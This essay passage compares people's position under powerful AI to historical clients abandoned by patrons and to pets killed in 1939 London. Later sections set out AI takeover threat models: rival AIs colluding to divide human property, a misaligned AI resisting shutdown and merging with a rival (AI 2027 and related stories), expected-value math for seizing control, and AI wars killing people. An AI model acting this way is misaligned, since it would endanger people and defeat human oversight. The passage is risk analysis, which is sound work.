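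A refuge that depends on a stand-off can also disappear when the rivals make peace. During Colombia's civil war, armed groups ordered farmers to leave up to 30% of the forest standing because it hid their camps and smuggling routes. The government and the largest rebel group made peace in 2016. Fires in protected areas that rebels had controlled then rose by 600% between 2017 and 2018, according to Daskin and Pringle, partly because the settlement opened forest land to farming and development. Rwanda likewise gave more than half of Akagera National Park in 1997 to returning refugees, who badly needed land.

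### The killing of pets in September 1939

Pets have much closer protectors than wild animals. When Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, owners in London began taking their cats and dogs to vets and animal charities to have them killed. The historian Hilda Kean, in *The Great Cat and Dog Massacre* (2017), estimates that at least 400,000 were killed in the first week, about 26% of those in the city. No bombs had yet fallen on London, and heavy bombing did not begin for another year.

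The government had not ordered the killing. An official committee on animals in air raids had advised owners to send pets to the countryside, and added that if they could not, "it really is kindest to have them destroyed". Many vets and charities urged people to wait. Owners expected bombs and poison gas, and many remembered the food shortages of the previous war. Some were about to join the army or leave the city. Kean describes killing pets as one of the chores of preparing a household for war, like sewing blackout curtains.

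Suppose an owner values a pet's safe life at 10, a slow death from injury or hunger at −20 and a quick death at 0. If p is the chance of the slow death, keeping the pet is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, so the owner keeps it only if p is below one third. An owner who values the quick death at −10 keeps the pet as long as p is below two thirds. The two owners care equally about suffering but disagree about how bad it is to kill an animal painlessly, and the animal cannot give its own view.

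The owners also acted on a forecast when they had their animals killed in September, a decision they could not undo. Many of them could have waited until the bombing started. Waiting was harder for people who had to leave within days.

Around three-quarters of London's cats and dogs survived that week, although their owners faced the same war and had read the same advice. Some owners sent their pets to the country, and the Duchess of Hamilton took in hundreds at an estate in Wiltshire. Many others kept their pets and shared food with them. A pet's survival depended heavily on one household's judgement, and even a household that loved its pet could judge badly.

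### Where the comparison with AI misleads

Carlsmith's chimpanzees are one example of a common comparison, which likens people's position under powerful AI systems to animals' position under people. The comparison helps show that a protector can care about a weaker party and still neglect it in an emergency, let its members die while preserving the population, or kill them out of kindness. The human patrons in earlier cases at least shared their clients' idea of what it meant to be alive and free.

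Unlike animals, which did not create people or shape human values, people build AI systems and choose how to train them. Training may fail to produce the values that developers intend, but it gives people a chance to influence AI systems before those systems become more capable than people. With pets, the stronger party shaped the weaker one, as when people bred dogs to suit themselves.

People can also explain what they want. A protector considering a mercy killing could ask them, and they could refuse. They can make agreements, keep records of promises and report broken ones. The Haudenosaunee and the harkis could do all this, but it often failed to protect them.

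Other differences make the comparison too hopeful. Hunters wanted meat, so they stopped looking for buffalo when buffalo became scarce. If people were dying as a side effect of competition between AI systems, scarcity might not protect the last survivors. Recovery would also be harder for people. Waterbuck need grass, water and few hunters, and a female can breed at about two years old. People take much longer to grow up, and most depend on farms, power stations and hospitals that a few survivors could not run.

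## What separated the protected from the abandoned

After Mozambique's civil war, outsiders still wanted large animals in Gorongosa and paid for rangers there for years. France had little use for the harkis after the 1962 ceasefire and left most of them in Algeria. The table compares these and other cases on six conditions that might explain who survived.

A bystander counts as "costly to conquer" if its army, its terrain or someone else's threat would have made an attacker suffer heavy losses. It counts as "useful only if left alone" if an attack would have cut off something the attacker wanted. A protector can be a patron, a friendly government or a group of neighbours. Its interest lasted if it still had a reason to help after the war, or after the bystander's first service to it had ended. "A seat at the settlement" means the bystander helped negotiate the deal that decided its future,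 and "a way out" means its members could reach safety. A dash means the condition did not arise.

| Case | What survived | Costly to conquer | Useful only if left alone | Protector's force on the spot | Protector's interest lasted | Seat at the settlement | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland and Sweden, 1939–45 | Lives, self-rule, independence | Yes | Yes | No protector | No protector | – | – |
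| Belgium, 1914–18 | Most lives; independence after four years | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Poland, 1772–95 | Most lives, no state | No | No | No | No | No | – |
| Haudenosaunee, 1701–63 | Self-rule, with less land | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | – |
| Ohio nations, 1794–95 | Most lives, little land | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Tlaxcala after 1521 | Self-rule, but disease killed most people | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
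| Harkis, 1962 | Most lives | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Iraqi Kurds, 1975 | Most lives at first, no self-rule | Partly | No | Withdrawn | No | No | Partly |
| Iraqi Kurds, 1991 | Most lives, self-rule | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Syrian Kurds, 2026 | Most lives, some rights | Partly | No | Leaving | No | Yes | Partly |
| Armenians, 1915 | Some lives | No | No | No | No | No | No |
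| Jews of Denmark, 1943 | Over 98% of lives | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | Yes |
| Jews of Bulgaria proper, 1943 | Nearly all lives | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Jews of Thrace and Macedonia, 1943 | Almost none | No | No | No protector | No | – | No |
| Gorongosa's large animals, 1977–92 | Most species, few individuals | No | No | No | Yes | – | Partly |

Many of these entries are judgement calls. Golson writes in the VoxEU column that Sweden, Switzerland, Spain and Portugal would all have lost if Britain or Germany had invaded, so "yes" under cost means that invasion would have been costly but possible. Danish Jews get "partly" for force because their protectors had boats, hiding places and some sympathetic police, but no army that could fight Germany.

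The column on lasting interest matches the outcomes better than whether a protector had forces nearby or whether the group had a seat at the settlement. All six groups with a "yes" in that column kept or regained something important, though many of their members died. Nearby forces did not guarantee help. British troops watched from Fort Miami as the Ohio nations retreated, and French soldiers in Algeria had orders not to go out and rescue harkis. A seat at the settlement was not essential either, since the Iraqi Kurds had no part in the 1991 ceasefire and still gained self-rule.

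### A simple model of the patron's choice

A rule with invented numbers illustrates why a patron's help may stop suddenly. The patron defends its client as long as

S + U > C.

S is how much the patron values the client's survival for its own sake. U is what the client contributes to the patron's struggle, such as fighters or bases. C is what the patron gives up by defending the client, including anything a rival offers it to abandon the client.

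Suppose a patron values a client at 1 regardless of the war (S) and at a further 6 while the war lasts (U), and the burden of defending it is 4 (C). During the war, the client's total value of 7 exceeds the burden, so the patron defends it. When the war ends, U falls to 0 and the total value drops to 1, so the patron leaves.

The patron cares as much about the client as before, and may have been sincere when it called the client a friend. A second patron, with an S of 5, would have stayed. But both patrons defend the client during the war, so the client can't tell from its patron's behavior which kind it has until it is no longer useful.

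The end of American support for the Syrian Kurds fits this closely, except that U fell only when Damascus offered to take over the SDF's work, almost seven years after the main fighting ended. The American envoy said that Syria's joining the coalition "shifts the rationale for the US-SDF partnership" (quoted in Yetkin Report, 2026). The United States completed its withdrawal on 16 April 2026, according to EUAA's *US-led coalition*, a briefing from the EU's asylum agency, and the Syrian government took over the American bases. Sources cited in Oweis's *How pressure and months of stalling finally brought about the SDF’s dissolution* (2026) said that prolonged American pressure had made it futile for the SDF to continue.

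Alliances between states can end in the same way. Walt (1997) says in *Why alliances endure or collapse* that they often collapse when members find other ways to protect themselves, see threats differently, or start to doubt their partners.

A patron can also drop a client that is still useful. The Iraqi Kurds were still tying down Iraqi troops in March 1975 when Iran abandoned them because Iraq offered it the border it wanted. In the example, a big enough offer could raise C from 4 to 8, above the 7 that defence is worth. The client may even cause the offer to rise, because an enemy will offer more to get rid of a client that is hurting it. If harder fighting raises U from 6 to 8 but also raises C from 4 to 7, the margin in favour of defence shrinks from 3 to 2.

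A small S is enough when helping takes little effort or risk. Danish Jews contributed almost nothing to their rescuers' own struggle, but the crossing was short and German patrols were lax. In 1996 the United States would not fight for Erbil, but it flew out thousands of people who had worked with it. With an S of 1, a patron that refuses to give up 4 for a war should still be willing to give up 0.5 for an evacuation.

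By that reasoning, France should have evacuated the harkis along with the settlers. The model can explain the refusal only if bringing the harkis to France had serious drawbacks for de Gaulle's government, which did not want them there. But adding drawbacks in this way would make the model fit any decision, so it would explain very little.

The London pet owners of 1939 are a different kind of exception to the model, which assumes that a protector who cares about a client will try to keep it alive. Many owners valued their animals for their own sake but had them killed because they expected worse to come. The model also predicts only what the patron decides, and Britain's decision to fight for Belgium in 1914 did not prevent four years of occupation. Golson's comparison of what an invader would gain and lose is more useful for the neutrals, which had no patron.

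### Evidence from other sponsors of rebels

Karlén (2019), in *Turning off the Taps*, ran a broader test on state support for rebel movements worldwide between 1975 and 2009, using survival analysis, the same family of methods Fazal used for states. Sponsors were more likely to stop helping rebels with whom they had no ethnic kinship. Many also withdrew as the Cold War was ending.

The kinship result suggests that S matters. The timing suggests that U does too, because a rebel army that had worn down a Cold War rival was less useful once the rivalry was over. But both measures could also reflect other factors. A government may support its ethnic kin because voters demand it, or because people who share its language make useful agents across the border. The end of the Cold War also left the Soviet Union with less money to support anyone.

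Threats and sanctions from other states seemed largely ineffective at making sponsors stop, which also fits the model badly because they should raise C. This may be because other states mainly threaten the sponsors most determined to continue. Karlén also measured when support ended, rather than what happened to the rebels afterwards.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Patrons also worry about what a client will do with their support. Snyder described two dangers of alliances, abandonment and entrapment in an ally's war. Reducing one tends to increase the other.

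Rubin (2026) explains in *High, Dry and Allied* that if a state backs its ally without conditions, the ally has less reason to leave but is more likely to start a fight. If the state holds back support, the ally becomes more cautious but may leave for a more dependable partner.

Snyder adds that a state wants to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its opponent without provoking it. Mixed signals can achieve all of this if everyone reads them correctly, but they can produce a worse result than a clear policy either way. In 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but his warning came too late to affect Germany's decisions. Historians still disagree about whether an earlier, clearer stand would have prevented the war.

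Snyder thought the dilemma was more severe among several great powers than between two superpowers. Before 1914, France and Russia needed each other about equally, and each could imagine the other changing sides. During the Cold War, Western European states had no other ally to turn to, so the United States could annoy them without much fear of losing them.

Most of the clients in the table were in a similar position to those Western Europeans, but far weaker. Fear of losing a client limits how badly a patron can treat it, but a patron has no such fear if the client has no alternative. In the early eighteenth century the Haudenosaunee could turn to France, so Britain kept sending them gifts. The harkis could not join the side they had been fighting. In 2019 the SDF could turn to Damascus and Russia when American troops moved aside, but by 2026 Russia had lost its influence and Damascus was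 attacking the SDF.

A client that fears abandonment can make this worse by taking on more of the patron's war to look loyal, which gives it new enemies and leaves fewer others it can ask for help. The SDF did this when it went beyond the Kurdish areas to fight Islamic State and then governed Arab towns that later rose against it.

Weapons are an uncertain sign of how much a patron cares about its client. Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016), in *To arm or to ally?*, argue that patrons choose between weapons and a formal alliance based on how much they share the client's security interests and whether the client can defend itself. A patron that signs a treaty risks its reputation if it later refuses to fight. A patron that sends weapons pays for them up front and can adjust the supply later. In 2015 the United States gave its 32 treaty allies only 2% of its foreign military financing and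 gave over 90% to five countries without a treaty. Regular deliveries that both sides expect to continue are a stronger signal than a single shipment. But a patron that sends many weapons without signing a treaty may want its client to fight while keeping the option to leave.

States can also easily use fear of entrapment as an excuse for abandoning an ally. Rubin counts it as entrapment only if the ally recklessly courts a war, and the disarmed harkis were in no position to do that. Helping them did risk renewed fighting, but they would not have been exploiting a French promise. Entrapment better describes cases where a client starts a revolt in the hope of foreign rescue, as the Kosovo Albanian rebels did.

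### Few cases, chosen for variety

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only 15 rows, so most combinations do not appear. The conditions also tend to occur together, as they did for the Iraqi Kurds in 1991, which makes it hard to tell which mattered.

Hindsight makes the column on lasting interest less reliable. If we infer that a protector cared because it kept helping, we can't then use its concern to explain the help. Denmark offers independent evidence of concern, because people hid Jews before anyone knew whether the rescue would work. Britain's concern for the Belgians is harder to separate from its wish to keep Germany away from the Channel.

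The cases chosen here are full of betrayals, which probably makes patrons look less loyal than they are. Cambridge Blog's *Great power interventions still predictable in an unpredictable world* (2025), which summarises research on four decades of great-power behaviour, reports that when great powers intervene in foreign civil wars, they overwhelmingly do so to rescue allies and protect clients. This does not show that most endangered clients get help. If 100 clients were in danger, patrons rescued 20 of them, and great powers also intervened five times for other reasons, 80% of interventions would protect clients even though only 20% of the endangered clients received protection.

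Luck also affected many of the outcomes. *How coherent a group were the European neutrals*, a student thesis by Worley, credits the neutrals' survival to diplomatic skill, good fortune and factors beyond their control. Danish Jews were lucky to live beside a narrow strait. The table records the strait as a way out, but nobody could have created it when they needed it.

### The condition that matters most

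The most important condition for bystanders that depend on someone else seems to be a protector whose reason to help outlasts the war. The best evidence comes from two comparisons in which one government treated two groups differently at the same time.

In March 1943 the Bulgarian government gave way to protests and spared the Jews of Bulgaria proper, but it handed over those of Thrace and Macedonia, even though its police controlled those areas too. In 1962 France took in the European settlers from Algeria while trying to keep out most harkis, the Algerians who had served as auxiliaries in its army. Settlers could leave more easily because many had French papers and could pay their own way. But France could clearly take in large numbers of people, and the main difference was whom its government regarded as French.

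In both comparisons the government had the same means of helping each group, so the difference lay mostly in its willingness. Willingness can come from need rather than affection. Spain continued to need Tlaxcalan soldiers and settlers for generations, which protected Tlaxcala's privileges about as well as affection could have. Willingness is not enough by itself, as Belgium's occupation and the killing of London's pets show, but a protector with both the means and a lasting reason to help usually did.

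The Syrian Kurds are the hardest case for this judgement. American interest in the SDF ended while the Kurds were under attack, and if the pattern of 1962 or 1975 had held, they would have lost nearly everything. They did lose self-rule, and Al-Monitor's *Capitulation or compromise?* (2026) calls the dissolution the end of that era and the start of a new political chapter in Damascus. But most Kurds survived, and their leaders gained government posts and language rights.

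Arms probably helped the Syrian Kurds. AFP's *Syrian Democratic Forces, supported then dropped by US* (2026) gives an estimate of 100,000 fighters for the SDF and Kurdish security forces before Arab members defected. The Kurds also negotiated for themselves, and Rudaw reports that politicians from Iraqi Kurdistan helped the American envoy mediate. American protection after 1991 had helped the Iraqi Kurds keep their own region, which put them in a position to help the Syrian Kurds 35 years later.

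The United States may also have kept a small interest in the Syrian Kurds, enough to justify a few months of diplomacy but not a war. In that case, the model fits after all. Or a weak group may be able to do without a lasting protector if it still has an army to trade away and its opponent wants foreign approval. That explanation will look stronger if the Kurds still have their posts and language rights in ten years.

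## Would rival AIs settle with each other at human expense?

Iran and Iraq settled their quarrel at the Kurds' expense in 1975, and native nations in North America lost out in much the same way in the treaties of 1763 to 1814. Several powerful AIs might also find it easiest to avoid fighting each other by dividing up what people own. But some writers think AIs would have good reasons to leave people's property alone.

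### The case for shared law

The economist Robin Hanson made the classic argument in his October 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared living in a future full of very capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who are law-abiding enough to respect their savings. What those neighbours enjoy or believe matters much less. Hanson thought that people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots used the same law with people as they used among themselves.

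AIs could instead have good laws for each other and give people no standing under them, much as people do with cattle. Guive Assadi explains why they might not in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026). If a group of AIs took people's property, each member would worry that the others would take its property next, and trade and investment would suffer. Assadi's example is Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. Alaska could not stop the other 49 states from amending the constitution and taking it. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust American property rights afterwards.

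Assadi therefore wants AIs to own property too, so that they would have something to lose in a revolt. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories (AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026). Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have the right to own property and make contracts. They argue that present law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Assadi reads their proposal as needing AIs to want human labour, whereas Assadi's own argument is meant to work even if people do no useful work.

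Other optimists take hope from species that coexist despite clashing goals. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. But most peaceful examples involve species that want little from each other. People have left plankton alone because they had no use for the space. Animals have often done badly when a stronger party wanted what they had, and those are the cases that matter here.

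### What the theory of war predicts

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory of war to people and AIs of roughly human ability. Two sides, A and B, are competing for a stock of resources, and a war would destroy a fraction d of it. If A would win with probability p, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. With even odds and a loss of 20%, each side expects to get 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the original stock by fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

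Goldstein expects this reasoning to fail quite often between people and AIs. The two sides may disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been such a war. AIs may also be gaining power so fast that people cannot trust them to keep today's bargain next year. This commitment problem can give people a reason to attack early.

The two sides may also lack what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect. A coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons can be one. An AI might have no cities or civilians, in which case people could not offer to spare its cities in exchange for theirs. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If one side fights without limits and the other is restrained, the first gets 0.3 and the second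 gets nothing. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be restrained too.

Rival AIs might understand each other better than people understand them, but they could still face some of these problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining could fail even between superintelligent agents that share their developers' aims.

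Successful bargaining wouldn't guarantee people a good outcome either. Suppose a group of AIs would beat people with 99% probability and lose 1% of all resources in the war. By fighting, the AIs can expect to end up with about 98% of resources and people with about 1%, so a peaceful bargain would leave people with between 1% and 2%. Goldstein adds that the model does not apply when the gap in power is extreme. People who step on an anthill don't bargain with the ants, because they lose almost nothing by fighting.

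AIs might also have a shared reason to act against people. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* considers a single misaligned AI that people might shut down. If the chance of a shutdown is 1% in each period and the AI values each period at 99% of the one before, then by the paper's formula seizing control is worthwhile if the AI gives up less than about 49 periods of its normal reward to do it. The paper assumes that the attempt always succeeds, and it leaves open whether two misaligned AIs would join forces or compete. If they could share that loss, a joint takeover might be worthwhile when neither would try it alone.

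### Rivals that divided continents

The best-known reply to Hanson that draws on history is a 2019 comment on the forum LessWrong by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He pointed out that European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided Africa, Asia and South America between them more or less peacefully. He imagined "a Hansonian prophet" in a Native American nation who recommended signing treaties and relying on the laws and balance of power that Europeans used among themselves. That prophet, he wrote, would have been "disastrously wrong". Kokotajlo thinks AIs could compete just as fiercely and still cut people out of their deals, "just as European powers so often did for their various native allies". He repeated the comment in 2022 in a discussion called *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*.

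History broadly supports the idea that rivals can settle at a weaker party's expense. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898, then divided the region by agreement the next year. These governments were no better at making binding promises than anyone else, so rivals don't need a special ability to cooperate to reach such settlements.

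The comparison fits less well for what happened next. Most colonised peoples lost their independence but survived as peoples, partly because Europeans wanted their labour. AIs that could do all the work themselves would lack that reason to keep people alive. Assadi points out that conquerors rarely took everything, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. But Assadi also thinks colonisers tended to take more when the gap in sophistication was wider, with Tasmania as the worst case. That pattern would be a bad sign for people facing far more capable AIs.

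Replying to Kokotajlo in the 2022 discussion, Hanson said he could believe that AIs would become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo had compared people facing AIs to horses, which humans once ganged up on. Hanson objected that horses did not build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human worked for a particular horse.

Kokotajlo responded by imagining Atlantis, an island ringed by cliffs that no army can climb without permission. Europeans arrive in 1500, and the Atlanteans buy their goods and bring in European workers. The Atlanteans' religion forbids them to learn how European technology works, just as people may be unable to keep up with AI research. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans would have lost power long before then, even though every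 European had come to serve or trade with them.

The story is a good argument against relying on having started out as the employer. But it assumes that the Europeans keep their own aims, which developers try to prevent in AI systems through training. Kokotajlo agrees that building the AIs gives people a huge advantage if they use it to solve that problem.

People might also try to ally with some of the AIs against the others. Kokotajlo accepts that this could work once, for example if people and all but one of the AIs joined to defeat the last one. The winners would then have to decide whom to turn on next, and people would be growing weaker relative to their partners. An AI could also win people's support with false promises, which might be easier than giving them anything.

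### Deals that people could not join

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects exclusion for a different reason. In a 2022 list of dangers, he wrote that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave people out, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how such deals might work. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or redesign themselves to be easier to check. They might also jointly build a third AI that both trusted to represent their interests. People could not safely take part because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

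Rival AIs could replace a war with a lottery if they jointly built an enforcer. Suppose AI A would beat AI B in a war four times out of five. They could avoid the damage by drawing lots at the same odds, with the winner taking everything. But if A lost the draw, it could attack anyway. B would then have to win both the draw and the war, so its chance of winning would fall from 20% to 4%, and it would refuse the lottery. B could accept if they together built a third AI that controlled both sides' weapons and carried out the result.

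Wei Dai, whose 2019 post prompted Kokotajlo's comment, argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs might even merge into a single agent with combined goals. For instance, if one wanted paper clips and the other staples, the merged AI might weight paper clips at 60% and staples at 40%. It would have no internal disputes, so it would not need the law that Hanson hoped would protect people. Dai added that an AI that people can shut down or change would have trouble merging with one that they cannot. The AIs most firmly under human control might therefore be left out of the merger, along with the people.

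Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, thought it quite implausible that all AIs would naturally merge. Assadi also gives some reasons to doubt that they would. Today's AIs are neural networks, which are opaque even to themselves, so an AI could not prove its intentions by sharing its network's contents. If two AIs built an enforcer together, one might hide a back door that the other could not find.

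If one AI can prove to a rival that it will keep a promise, developers might be able to use the same method to check how it plans to treat them. People may therefore get better at overseeing AIs as AIs get better at trusting each other. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger if AIs are so far ahead that people can't use these methods themselves or trust an AI to use them on their behalf.

### A bargain among three parties

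An example with invented numbers separates the effect of good bargaining from that of the bargainers' goals. AIs A and B each control 45% of the world's resources, and people control the other 10%. If A and B agree to, they can take people's share, losing 2 percentage points to damage and effort. Neither can take it alone, because the other would treat that as an attack.

| Outcome | A | B | People |
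|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their share | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| A and B take people's share | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| A and B leave people enough to live on | 48 | 49 | 1 |

Taking people's 10 points would use up 2, so if neither AI cares about people, each gains 4 by splitting the remaining 8. People could offer A 5 of their points to refuse, which would raise A's total from 45 to 50. But B could respond by letting A have all 8, which would raise it to 53. To beat that, people would have to give A more than 8 points, leaving themselves with less than the 2 that robbing them would have used up. A could also accept the points and take the rest later.

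Taking people's share could even make peace possible between A and B. Suppose each AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war for everything, and that the war would destroy 20% of the total. Each then expects 0.6 × 80, or 48 points, from fighting. They can't divide their own 90 points so that both get at least 48. If they also take people's share, they have 98 points to divide, and 49 each is better than war. Similarly, Russia, Prussia and Austria eased their rivalry in 1772 by taking Polish land.

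Now suppose A values people's survival as much as 2 points of resources, and people need 1 point to live. A can propose that the AIs take 9 points from people instead of 10, with A accepting the whole loss. B still gets 49 points, so it has no reason to object. A gets 48 points plus survival worth 2, which is better than the 49 it would get if the AIs took everything.

So a fairly small concern for people's lives is enough to save them here, and the AIs' ability to make a reliable deal helps. But people still lose nine-tenths of their property, because leaving them all of it would give A only 45 plus 2. A would protect their full share only if it cared about their wealth or freedom as well as their lives.

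### Could people be included?

AIs that coordinate better can more easily get what they jointly want. Whether that leaves people out depends on what the AIs want and how much power people still have.

AIs could include people as owners in a settlement if they feared that taking human property would endanger their own. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would fear this, since someone who takes eggs from a hen in his own barn does not get a reputation among his neighbours as a thief. American history gives their view some support. The United States took native land for more than a century while its citizens went on trusting each other's deeds and contracts, so the damage to property rights fell largely on native people. Assadi replies that breaking treaties did hurt the United States, because it made other nations less willing to negotiate and made the wars with them worse. The United States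 still kept taking land.

The line between citizens and native nations was easy to draw because they mostly lived under separate laws. Assadi thinks people would be safer if many different AIs developed gradually inside human companies and legal systems, because "AIs against people" would then be a less obvious division. The same law protects Amazon and a far less sophisticated ice-cream seller on a beach. This protection would fail if one AI suddenly outgrew everyone else by improving its own software, because it would no longer need anyone's trust. Assadi gives such runaway self-improvement a 5–10% chance.

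People could also keep a say as voters. Goldstein suggests letting AIs take part in democratic institutions, which might let them pursue their interests peacefully. But a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI, so if each copy had a vote, people would soon be a minority. Hanson's 2009 post warned that large numbers of newcomers might vote to overturn the law that protected everyone else. A rule could reserve a majority for people, but someone would have to enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They expect the humans living there would soon hold the real power.

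People might also survive because one of the negotiating AIs cares about them, as A does in the example. They would then need neither votes nor the power to protect their property, but their fate would depend on what that AI valued and how strong it was.

### The deals in *AI 2027*

American and Chinese AIs make a deal in both endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the race ending, neither AI shares its developers' aims. The two countries sign what they think is a peace treaty, which replaces both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The old AIs have negotiated a compromise between their own goals and built it into Consensus-1, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

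In the slowdown ending, American developers discover that their AI is misaligned, shut it down and build a safer one that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. China's AI is still misaligned, but it is less capable and has less computing power. *AI 2027*'s summary says that the United States gives China's AI some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. China's leaders, who had relied on their AI as a patron, later realise that it has sold them out, although the Chinese people survive.

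The American AI's goals account for much of the difference between these endings, as A's values do in the three-party example. The scenario is not evidence for that conclusion, because it assumes what each AI wants and how strong it is. Kokotajlo also wrote the comment about native allies, so the scenario does not independently support it.

A later AI Futures Project story, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes some of the assumptions. Three American companies are nearly tied, and a misaligned AI called Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then joins China's AI in something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two systems work together so closely that neither can easily betray the other. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong version, the eventual treaty lets Agent-4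 use at most 25% of the resources in space and the Chinese AI at most 50%, and people distribute the rest. An AI called Consensus-1 enforces the treaty with a robotic police force. People do much better under this treaty than in the race ending, but they still depend on an AI to uphold it.

AI Futures Project has since revised the forecasts in *AI 2027*, mainly on timing and speed. At publication, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its median estimate was later. The team now tracks when AI companies will have an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as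 *AI 2027* had predicted. It also lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because the team's model now accounts for the training an AI needs before it benefits from better software.

A slower takeoff would give rivals more time to catch up with the leader, and so make a world of several strong AIs more likely. It would also give governments more time to reach a settlement of their own while they still control the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a settlement between the United States and China in which auditors would monitor data centres and chip factories in both countries. Each country could then be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were in places it could inspect. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

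## How a war between AIs could kill people

In the three-party example, A's slight concern for people kept them alive because A had a deal with B and could spare a point. If rival AIs fight instead of settling, slight concern may not be enough to protect them. Weapons and sabotage could destroy what people need to survive. An AI could seize land and power supplies to outbuild its rival, or its factories could make Earth uninhabitable. One side could also attack people for helping the other.

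### Weapons and sabotage

AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity and cooling. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) warns that this could make war more tempting, because an attacker might do substantial harm by hitting data centres alone. It also says that countries might fight over data centres, chip factories and raw materials.

People and AIs depend on much of the same equipment. A power station that feeds a data centre often feeds homes, hospitals and water pumps too. In 2015, Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 Ukrainians, and engineers restored it within hours. A war between AIs could black out whole regions for months and prevent repairs. Cities would soon run short of water, and then of food and medicine.

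An AI might also use human weapons against people. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking human orders, then rebuild with the surviving robots. An AI that feared that a rival would seize power would have more reason to take this risk. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of all people.

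*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that people who see a war as a struggle for survival may accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of defeat. An AI that no longer needed people would have less to lose from human extinction than human leaders, who would die too.

Greenblatt points out that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from causing mass deaths, for example by releasing a pandemic. If each of ten AIs independently had a 5% chance of gaining from this, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would.

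### Why a few days could matter

Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all life on Earth for its energy and materials. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should have asked how much the AI would gain. Christiano guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

The gain is so small because almost everything an AI could use is in space. Keeping Earth livable would mainly delay the AI, probably by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, that delay would put a tiny share of distant galaxies permanently out of reach. An AI that cared even very slightly about people's survival should therefore spare them. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting nature and on many other things they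 care about only a little.

If all the AIs slow down together, they lose almost nothing in the long run. But in a war, an AI that gets ahead of the others by a few days may end up with a much larger share of everything. Christiano called this kind of conflict "the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover".

Suppose two AIs have equal numbers of factories, which double every 30 days, and one AI stops building for 10 days to move people to safety. Its rival will then have 2^(10/30), or about 1.26, times as many factories. If that lead cuts the first AI's chance of winning everything from 50% to 40%, its expected share falls by a tenth of all the resources at stake. That loss is a hundred million times the billionth it would have given up without a rival. An AI that valued people's survival at a millionth of all resources would therefore save them if it had no rival, but let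 them die in this race.

In the rule for patrons, S is the same in both cases and only C has changed. The two AIs could avoid the problem by both stopping for ten days, if each could trust the other to stop.

Soares answered that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. Christiano's argument does depend on the rivals staying closely matched. An AI with eight times as many factories as its rival could lose ten days of growth and still have more than six times as many.

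### An uninhabitable Earth

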